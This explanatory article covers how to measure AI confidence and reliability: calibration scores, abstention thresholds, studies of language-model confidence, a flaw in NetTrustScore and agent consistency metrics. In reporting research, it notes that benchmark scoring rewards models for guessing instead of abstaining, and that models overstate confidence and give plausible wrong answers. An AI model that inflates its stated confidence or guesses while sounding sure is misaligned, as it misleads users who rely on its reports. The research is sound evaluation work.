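In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a weather forecaster who announced a 70% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the equivalent example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7. They note that a network can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence.

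If the mole app did this for the ten moles above, its ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0. Its AUROC would also fall, from 0.69 to 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. The Brier score would rise from 0.19 to 0.21, correctly showing that the app had become slightly less useful.

The Brier score is much less informative when one outcome is rare. In the Basel study, where about one lesion in 200 was a melanoma, an app that always displayed "harmless, 99.5%" would be calibrated and would have a Brier score of about 0.005, which looks much better than 0.19. Testers can guard against this by comparing a network's Brier score with the score they would get by always stating the base rate for the same cases. Here the two scores are the same, so the app adds no information beyond the base rate.

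Calibration over a whole population can also hide errors in parts of it. Schlicker and colleagues' melanoma detector is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. If two thirds of its users have light skin and it always displays 90% confidence, it is calibrated overall, but the displayed figure is 5 points too low for users with light skin and 10 points too high for users with dark skin. Users need to know how often the app is right for people like them when it displays 90%, which a single published ECE doesn't show.

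AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If the app raised every 0.9 to 0.99 and every 0.6 to 0.98, the AUROC would still be 0.69, even though the user would see near certainty next to answers that are wrong half the time.

Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, and the maker picks the constant that best fits examples with known answers. Dividing the raw scores behind "harmless, 83%" by 2 lowers the confidence to 69% without changing the answer. In an app with two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two photographs gets the higher confidence, so it doesn't affect discrimination. A maker whose app discriminates poorly needs a better network or some other source of information about each answer.

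### Abstaining below a threshold

The most practical way for a casual user to use a network's confidence is to act on an answer only when the confidence is high enough. In the example of the ten moles, suppose the user ignores every answer with a confidence below 0.8 and sees a doctor instead. Six answers remain, and five are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 83%. But the user makes four visits to the doctor, two of them for moles that the app had judged correctly. Researchers plot this trade-off as an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy on the remaining answers changes as the threshold goes up.

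The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a user thinks that wrongly accepting "harmless" would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Measured in unnecessary visits, the expected harm of accepting a "harmless" with confidence c is then 50 × (1 − c), and the harm of going to the doctor is 1. Accepting is the better choice only if c is above 0.98, so this user should not rely on "harmless, 83%".

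The calculation needs both calibration and discrimination. Without calibration, the user can't know that 0.98 on the screen means a 2% chance of error. A threshold is also useless without discrimination, because if an app always displays 70%, the user can only accept all of its answers or none. Even with both, some errors get through. The one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 would pass a threshold of 0.8, and its high confidence might make the user less likely to check it.

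Most users won't do this arithmetic, but the app's maker can build in the threshold so that the app displays "no reliable result, please see a doctor". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar uses for language models: when a model is unsure of its answer, a service could abstain, pass the question to a stronger model, ask a person to review it or spend more computation on it.

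It also helps to know why the confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty in the input itself from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned. The standard measures treat both alike. If a photograph is too dark for anyone to judge the mole, the app could ask for another. If it clearly shows a kind of mole that was missing from the training data, another photograph would not help, and the user needs a doctor.

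Developers have had little reason to build models that abstain. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, according to work by Adam Kalai and others that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite. A blind guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a point on average, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess rather than abstain. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

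### How well calibrated are language models?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. The model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, and the tenth root of that is 0.9. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or look for hedging and refusals in the text. These measures can disagree. Chatbot users see only the text, so tests of stated percentages come closest to what a casual user could get.

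Training affects the signals differently. Developers usually finish training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers it towards answers that people rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage but less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites evidence that the confidence percentages that models trained this way state can be more reliable than their underlying probabilities.

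In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy material, such as school science questions. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, while confidence follows only loosely. As a result, the models' stated confidence is most inflated on the questions where a warning would be most useful to the user.

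One of their question sets, LifeEval, allows an unusually clear test because the true probabilities are known. The researchers gave a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at death and to give the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They then compared that probability with US government life tables. The models' guesses were about equally good, with a true success rate of 48% to 55%, but some models judged their chances of success much more accurately than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 53.4%, and its guesses succeeded 53.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was 79.8%, but its guesses succeeded only 53.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.267. The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, against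 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' overall confidence was 34.2%, while the true success rate was 9.6%.

ConfidenceBench covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some require careful arithmetic or spatial imagination. Others ask for the exact word at some position in a famous book, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated a probability with each answer.

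The two models named above had the best Brier scores, both about 0.103. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the answers it gave with high probabilities were wrong. It was one of the newest models in the test, but it did worse than Google's previous generation.

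ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different things, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, because its Brier score and the winner's are the same to three decimal places. Their human volunteer provides better evidence. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as the best models. Someone with that accuracy who stated 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. The volunteer must have known fairly well which answers were guesses. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gives 0.143, so its stated probabilities also carried real information, but they improved its score by less.

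These results come from questions designed to trip models up, and one volunteer can't represent people in general. Multiple-choice questions are also easier to score than the open requests most people type into a chatbot. Researchers haven't agreed on how to define a right answer to an open request, or a model's confidence in it.

A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of success for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a conjecture it settled had a higher stated probability than one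 it didn't about 71% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, and the test was demanding because the model had already excluded every conjecture it rated below 50%. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the stated percentages were accurate.

Users can rarely find calibration figures for the model they use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. They describe the check as an illustration, not a complete survey. The omission is hard to excuse on technical grounds, because the standard measures need only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, and most of the benchmarks already supply both.

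### NetTrustScore

Developers can publish a network's ECE, AUROC and Brier score, but most people can't interpret these numbers. In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (2020), Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI, tried to replace them with a simpler measure of trustworthiness that would be easy to compute and that end users could interpret. TechTalks' *How do you measure trust in deep learning?* (2020) presented the result as practical for everyday use.

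Wong and colleagues began with a thought experiment. An oracle who knows all the answers questions somebody and asks how far to trust a person who gives wrong answers with great confidence, or one who gives right answers hesitantly. The researchers assume that trust should be lower the more confident a wrong answer is, and lower the less confident a right answer is. They support this with psychological experiments in which people thought less of somebody who turned out to have been confidently wrong.

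From these assumptions they build four measures, each summarising the one before:

- Question-answer trust is a score for a single answer. If the answer is right, the score is C^α, where C is the confidence. If it is wrong, the score is (1 − C)^β. The exponents α and β set how strongly the score reacts to hesitant right answers and to confident wrong ones, and Wong and colleagues set both to 1. A "harmless" with a confidence of 0.83 then scores 0.83 if the mole is harmless and 0.17 if it isn't.
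- Trust density is the distribution of these scores over all the questions that received one particular answer, drawn as a smooth curve.
- The trust spectrum is the average score for each possible answer, set side by side.
- NetTrustScore is the average of the trust spectrum, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs. It is a single number between 0 and 1.

Wong and colleagues tried the measures on four image networks that were well known at the time, using 2,500 photographs from ImageNet. The table gives their results. The column for overall mean confidence isn't in the paper but follows from the other figures.

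| Network | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.724 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.808 | 0.776 |

The more detailed measures seem useful to developers. The trust spectrum showed that all four networks scored poorly on the answers "screen" and "monitor", and the trust density for ResNet-50 on "screen" had two separate peaks, one made up of very untrustworthy answers. An engineer would then know which photographs to examine. The maker of a mole app could likewise plot the average score for each type of lesion.

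NetTrustScore itself added little in this test, since it ranked the four networks in the same order as accuracy did. All four were also overconfident, by about 5 to 8 percentage points on average, and the score does not show this.

### Why NetTrustScore rewards overstated confidence

With both exponents at 1 and every photograph counting equally, the formula for NetTrustScore reduces to

accuracy × mean confidence when right + error rate × (1 − mean confidence when wrong).

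For ResNet-50 this gives 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435, or about 0.777, which matches the published 0.776 apart from rounding. The values for the other three networks also match.

The formula has a consequence that Wong and colleagues don't discuss. The derivation that follows isn't in their paper, but it needs only their definition. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the network reports a confidence of c. With probability p the answer scores c, and with probability 1 − p it scores 1 − c. The expected score is

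pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c.

This is a straight line in c. If p is above one half, the expected score rises with c and is highest at c = 1. A network that is right 51% of the time about some kind of mole would therefore get its best expected score by reporting complete certainty. If p is below one half, the expected score falls as c rises, so the best report is the lowest one available. The true probability is never the best report, except when p is exactly one half and every report scores the same. NetTrustScore is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

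In the example of the ten moles, suppose three versions of the app give the same ten answers, seven of them right, and differ only in the confidence they display.

| Confidence displayed | ECE | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) | NetTrustScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as before | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| always 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| always 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

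The version that always displays 100% is the most dangerous of the three because it gives three people in ten false certainty. It has the worst Brier score but the best NetTrustScore, while the version that accurately displays 70% has the worst NetTrustScore.

Question-answer trust with exponents of 1 equals 1 minus the distance between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The Brier score squares this distance, which penalizes exaggeration by making a large miss count for much more than several small ones. Without squaring, the small gains from higher confidence on the right answers outweigh the losses on the wrong ones whenever most answers are right.

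Raising β, which Wong and colleagues suggest for clinical uses to penalize overconfident mistakes more heavily, doesn't help. With β above 1, the expected score pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)^β curves upwards, so its highest point is still at one of the ends, which is c = 1 when p is above one half. A wrong answer given with complete certainty already scores zero, so a higher β only lowers the scores of wrong answers given with less certainty. At p = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the expected score for reporting the true probability from 0.58 to 0.52, while the expected score for reporting 1 stays at 0.70. Setting both exponents below 1 reduces the exaggeration without removing it. If both are one half, the confidence with the highest expected score for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is about 84%.

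The flaw applies to each answer separately, so displaying 100% for every answer doesn't always raise the score. For ResNet-50 it would lower the score from 0.776 to 0.756, because some of the network's low-confidence answers were probably more likely wrong than right. The maker would do better to raise every confidence above one half to 1 and reduce the others as far as possible. A mole app with only two classes has no confidences below one half, so its maker gains by displaying 100% every time, as long as each answer is more likely right than wrong.

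The thought experiment leads to this result because it considers only the extremes. Everybody distrusts a person who is confidently wrong, and it may be sensible to prefer a confident expert to a hesitant one. But a person who says "I'm 70% sure" and is right seven times out of ten has judged their own knowledge correctly. Under Wong and colleagues' rule, that person loses points for hesitating on the seven right answers and loses more for overconfidence on the three wrong ones. The oracle can judge each answer separately because it knows the truth, but a user has to rely on the stated confidence being accurate before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

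The claim that the score is interpretable also lacks support, since the paper reports no test with users. A single number can be hard to interpret even when it is easy to read. A network that is right 70% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a NetTrustScore of 0.70. So does a network that is right 90% of the time and always reports 75% confidence. Most users would much prefer the second network, but the score does not distinguish between the two. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "by no means perfect" and hope these will lead to better ones.

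### Scores that don't rely on the network's own confidence

All the measures so far take the network's reported confidence as their raw material. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, argue that a classifier may not be the best judge of its own answers and propose an outside check. Their trust score compares a new example with the training data in three steps:

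1. For each class, discard the training examples that lie far from the others, since these may be mislabelled or odd.
2. Measure the distance from the new example to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and the distance to the nearest example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the app labels a mole harmless. If the nearest harmless mole in the training data is at distance 2 and the nearest melanoma is at distance 4, the trust score is 2. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.5, which is a warning that the network chose a class even though another is closer. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so it can be used to rank answers but doesn't show a user how often they are right.

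Jiang and colleagues tested whether high trust scores identified right answers and low scores identified wrong ones. On five small datasets with few measurements per example, and with three types of classifier, the trust score did this better than the classifier's own confidence. On images of handwritten digits, house numbers and small colour photographs, it offered little or no improvement, and on a set of photographs in 100 classes the result was essentially negative. Distances are less informative when each example consists of thousands of values. Jiang and colleagues also measured distances inside the network, in layers that had already condensed the image, but this made little difference. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined information about neighbouring examples with the classifier's own output.

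"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high enough trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. That agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. If some melanomas look exactly like harmless moles in a photograph, even the best possible classifier will get them wrong, and a high trust score will not reveal the error.

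DeepTrust, which Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020) introduced in *There Is Hope After All*, takes the training data itself into account. It uses subjective logic, a form of reasoning that treats ignorance separately from doubt. An opinion about a statement divides a total of 1 between belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, and adds a base rate a, which is the probability one would assume without any evidence. Trustworthiness is then b + ua. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

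b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

If an app classifies seven moles correctly and three incorrectly, belief is 7/12, disbelief is 3/12 and uncertainty is 2/12. With a base rate of one half, trustworthiness is 8/12, or 0.67. After 700 correct answers and 300 incorrect ones, trustworthiness would be just under 0.70 and uncertainty would be almost zero. Showing uncertainty separately is a strength, because a casual user should know whether a figure comes from ten cases or a thousand.

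DeepTrust combines such opinions through the whole network. It starts with an opinion about the training data, passes it through the weights alongside the ordinary calculation, and merges it with evidence from training about how often the outputs came close to the correct labels. Whoever collected the data has to supply the opinion about it, which makes the method hard to check. Cheng and colleagues applied it to forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election and obtained a trustworthiness of 0.21 for "Clinton wins" and 0.5 for "Trump wins". They present this as a warning that the confident forecasters of the time could have used. But the calculation came after the election, it concerns a single event, and the two figures don't add up to 1, so they aren't the chances of the two outcomes. A tester can check a confidence of 0.8 by collecting many answers given with that confidence and counting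 whether about 80% are right, but there is no comparable way to check a trustworthiness of 0.21.

*Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. It reports that this version no longer needs a person to supply an opinion about the data. Its score still measures trustworthiness by the method's own definition.

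Recent medical work tries using agreement between several networks as another source of evidence. Di Biasi, De Marco and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy digital health*, propose a preliminary "Trustworthiness Indicator" and try it on melanoma and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Their working hypothesis is that doctors can rely more on a set of networks if the networks are accurate and their saliency maps highlight the same areas. A hospital system could display the indicator beside the diagnosis, and doctors would seek a second opinion when the value is low.

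Di Biasi and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis that needs more validation, and they want the indicator to supplement the usual measures of performance. The idea is reasonable when networks make unrelated mistakes, because unrelated mistakes seldom coincide. But networks trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes. Di Biasi and colleagues mention research on networks that classified images by irrelevant features such as hospital logos. If most of the melanoma photographs in a collection came from one hospital and had its logo in the corner, every network might learn to identify melanoma by the logo. Their saliency maps would agree closely, and their accuracy on test images from the same collection would be high.

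## Consistency and failures that users can foresee

A user who doubts an answer can ask the question again. If the question has one right answer and the replies differ, at least one is wrong. Matching replies are harder to interpret, because some networks make different mistakes on each run and others repeat the same ones. How much a user gains from consistency depends on where the errors occur and whether the user can foresee them.

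### Twelve metrics for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to measure consistency. Their test with rephrased prompts was part of a larger study. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge equipment, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the testers do |
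|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | run each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | tool failures, changed data formats, rephrased prompts | compare accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | calibration, discrimination, Brier score | ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | compliance with rules, severity of violations | have another language model examine the record of the run |

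The metrics for actions compare the steps an agent takes on different runs. Suppose a travel-booking agent searches, reads and then books on one run, and reads, searches and then books on the next. It gets full marks for types of action because it used the same ones both times. But turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three, so the similarity in order is one third. The metric for resources covers cost, running time and the like. It divides the standard deviation of each resource across runs by its mean, averages these ratios and raises e to the negative of that average. An agent whose only recorded resource is time, and which takes 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 30, scores 0.61.

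The name "predictability" can mislead, because it refers to whether an agent's own confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, not whether a person could have foreseen the failures. A voice assistant that mishears people in noisy rooms may give no confidence score, yet its users soon learn when to check what it wrote down. An agent could also estimate its chances of success accurately while failing on tasks that no user would think risky. Its users would then depend entirely on the agent's makers to display the estimates.

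Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it. Some variation remains because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy the servers are.

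### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the most important of these metrics for ordinary users. If an agent succeeds on a share p of repeated runs of one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Its overall score is the average over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at one quarter, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by one quarter and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score is therefore 0 when p is one half and 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline's agent handles the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice. Its consistency is 0.04, whichever decision is correct.

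Measuring consistency over only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every run has a true consistency of 0, but it will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its measured score will average 0.2. In general, the expected excess is 4p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs, where p is the chance of success on each run. This matters when a maker publishes a single score, because fewer runs tend to produce a higher one.

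### Two years of agents

Over the two years the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The gains were mostly in calibration, where many early models did badly, and in safety, where the newest models broke the rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Most agents recovered well when the testers made tools fail.

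Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat or, for some of the most recent models, got worse. These models had become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at identifying the tasks they would fail. Even on τ-bench, ignoring the lowest-confidence answers raised most models' accuracy no more than ignoring answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

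Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Smaller models may also score well because the formula gives a model full consistency on a task it fails in all five runs. Rabanser and colleagues note this effect on GAIA's hardest questions, where low accuracy probably made some models more consistent. A ranking by consistency alone would therefore mix agents that reliably succeed with agents that reliably fail.

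The two benchmarks, which include only 26 airline tasks, are a narrow base for general claims. The study also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools, and a different scaffold might change the results. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's online dashboard, warns that an agent that is reliable on open-ended research may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa, so users can't infer much about one kind of work from a score on another.

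### Agents A and B

Suppose a user can choose between agent A, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and agent B, which always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other. Agent A's consistency is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. Agent B's consistency is 1, although its accuracy is only 50%, and an agent that fails at everything would also score 1.

With a 90% success rate, Agent A has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a person who lets it file one expense report a week should expect at least one bad report in most ten-week periods. If those ten reports are all the same kind of task, Agent B has a 50% chance of getting them all right, because that kind of task is either in the half it gets right or not. If the user instead gives Agent B ten unrelated tasks picked at random, the chance of ten successes drops to about one in a thousand.

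Which agent is better for a casual user depends on whether the user can tell the halves apart. Suppose a success saves 10 minutes, and a failure the user doesn't notice in time wastes either 10 or 100 minutes. If the user doesn't give a task to an agent, they do it by hand, which neither saves nor wastes time. The table shows the minutes saved over 100 tasks.

| How the user works | A failure wastes 10 minutes | A failure wastes 100 minutes |
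|---|---|---|
| Agent A on every task | 800 | −100 |
| Agent B on every task | 0 | −4,500 |
| Agent B only on the half it can solve | 500 | 500 |

Users should prefer Agent B only if they can tell the halves apart and a failure wastes more than 40 minutes. Otherwise, they should prefer Agent A. When a failure wastes 100 minutes, Agent A isn't worth using, even though it is right 90% of the time.

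But the user has to be very good at telling the halves apart. If they sort nine out of ten tasks correctly and each failure wastes 100 minutes, Agent B will solve 45 of the tasks they give it and fail on five, so the user will lose 50 minutes overall.

Agent A looks better again if failures are obvious and harmless, as when a program won't run. The user can try again, and if the runs are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 99% of the time, whereas retrying doesn't help with Agent B.

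Rabanser and colleagues make a similar comparison in response to the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect agent would be, but point out that of two imperfect agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" and the other unpredictably. The first can be debugged and kept away from the tasks it fails. But not everyone can identify a fixed subset. A developer can find the half of tasks that Agent B fails by running a thousand tasks with known answers, which a casual user doesn't have. Publishing Agent B's consistency score wouldn't help, because users couldn't tell from it which tasks the agent fails.

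Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### One question asked ten times

Real systems lie somewhere between Agents A and B. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a test by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues, who took 719 hypotheses from business research papers. They asked ChatGPT whether the research supported each hypothesis, repeating each question ten times in identical words.

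| | Mid-2024 (ChatGPT-3.5) | Mid-2025 (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Average consistency per question | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses correctly identified | 13.6% | 16.4% |

If each answer in 2025 had been right with an independent probability of 80%, as with an agent like A, only about 11% of the hypotheses would have received ten correct answers. In fact, 72.9% did, so the errors were concentrated on certain hypotheses, as they are with Agent B. On the remaining 27.1%, only about a quarter of the answers were right.

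The last row explains much of this. ChatGPT tended to answer that the research supported the hypothesis, whether or not it did. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time but spotted only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "yes" would have been right at least 76% of the time, with perfect consistency. The rise in consistency between the two years is therefore not clearly an improvement. Both models were free or lightweight, not the strongest of their time, and the questions came from one academic field.

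A user who knew of this bias could accept "no" more readily than "yes". Few users know of it, and they cannot detect it from a fluent "yes".

### Errors where people expect them

A failure is foreseeable if it falls where users expect errors. Testers can measure this by showing people the tasks before the network answers and asking which ones it might get wrong. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and users mark 25 questions as risky. If the marked questions include 15 of the errors, users who check them are left with five errors in the other 75 answers, or about 7%. If they include only five, the other 75 answers contain 15 errors, or 20%, so after 25 checks users have no more reason to trust the remaining answers than they did before.

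People usually expect a machine to make more errors on tasks that seem harder to them. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues tested what happens when a machine violates this expectation. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. For some, the aid made errors only on hard trials, and for others it also made errors on easy ones. The second group trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the hard trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

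Their reaction was wrong for a machine whose errors on easy cases had nothing to do with its skill on hard ones. It would have been sensible towards a human colleague, since someone who misses an obvious target will probably miss a hidden one. Similarly, if a mole app labels one photograph of a coffee stain "melanoma", a user could dismiss a later alarm about a real mole, even if the app is excellent on moles.

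Language models make such errors too. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared how hard people judged tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions with how well three families of models, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, did on them. The models tended to fail more often on tasks that people found hard, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to safely stop checking the answers. Later models avoided fewer questions than early ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who were asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones.

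Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. Some apparent mistakes are also due to flawed questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed mislabelled and ambiguous questions from popular benchmarks of simple tasks. On some of the benchmarks, these questions had caused about nine tenths of the models' apparent errors. Almost every frontier model still made genuine mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

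Developers have since begun to test models specifically on easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary prompts that check whether models solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Google reports that leading models have made significant progress over six months, and invites the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. This would make errors on easy questions rarer, but the remaining ones would be no easier to foresee, and a user who has seen a model answer a hundred simple questions correctly has less reason to check the next answer.

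Models also predict poorly which problems they will get wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring, and separately had each model rate the difficulty of every task from 1 to 10. The models correctly rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their other ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded. The red herring lowered the share of correct answers by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points among tasks that a model solved at least half the time without it. The drop was largest on problems that the model had rated as easy. Because the ratings came from models rather than people, the result doesn't directly measure whether users can foresee failures, but it suggests that a warning based on a model's difficulty ratings would often miss the problems where the user needs one.

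### What people infer from a few answers

Users usually see a network get something right or wrong and guess from that what else it can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) called this the human generalization function and collected about 19,000 examples of it across 79 kinds of task. They showed people how a model had done on one question and recorded how much more or less likely people then thought it was to answer another correctly.

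People generalized about what a model could do in structured ways that a program could learn to predict. Vafa and colleagues then used the predicted beliefs to simulate which questions people would entrust to various language models, and tested the models on them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones.

That result is possible even though the more capable model is right more often overall, because its correct answers can lead people to rely on it for tasks where it is weak. Suppose a model answers a hard question about contract law correctly. Someone who would trust a lawyer after such an answer may now trust the model to count the days until a deadline, and it may get the count wrong. A weaker model would have done less harm, because it would have failed the contract question and the person would have counted the days on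 a calendar.

GPT-4 is an old model now, and newer models may not have the particular failures that drove the result. But the same mechanism applies to any model whose abilities are grouped differently from a person's. It is also hard for users to correct for this alone, because learning a model's actual pattern of abilities takes many answers that they know to be right or wrong.

Users learn when an AI fails more easily if its failures follow a simple pattern. In an experiment published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues varied the conditions under which a simulated AI adviser made mistakes. People worked better with the adviser when its errors followed a short rule, and when it erred every time the rule applied rather than only sometimes. A mole-checking app that fails on every mole under a fingernail is easier to work with than one that fails on a third of dark moles with an irregular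 edge, even if the second makes fewer mistakes.

### Updates that break what users have learned

When a user does learn where a network fails, that knowledge can become outdated once the maker replaces the network. In another 2019 paper, Bansal and colleagues studied such updates. They measured a new version's compatibility with the old one as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

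Suppose the old mole app is right about 80 of 100 moles, and its owner has learned to act on those 80 answers and take the other 20 moles to a doctor. The new version is right about 88 moles. It fixes 16 of the old version's 20 errors but introduces eight new ones, so it keeps 72 of the 80 correct answers and its compatibility is 0.90. If she keeps her old habits, the more accurate app is worse for her, because she now acts on eight wrong answers and still visits the doctor for 16 moles that the new version judges correctly.

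In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, updates that made the AI more accurate but less compatible with the old version could lower the performance of the person and the AI together. Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent this, because it aims only for higher overall accuracy. The researchers proposed adding a penalty during training for errors that the old version didn't make. A large penalty sacrifices some accuracy, but they found that developers could often make updates much more compatible with little loss of accuracy.

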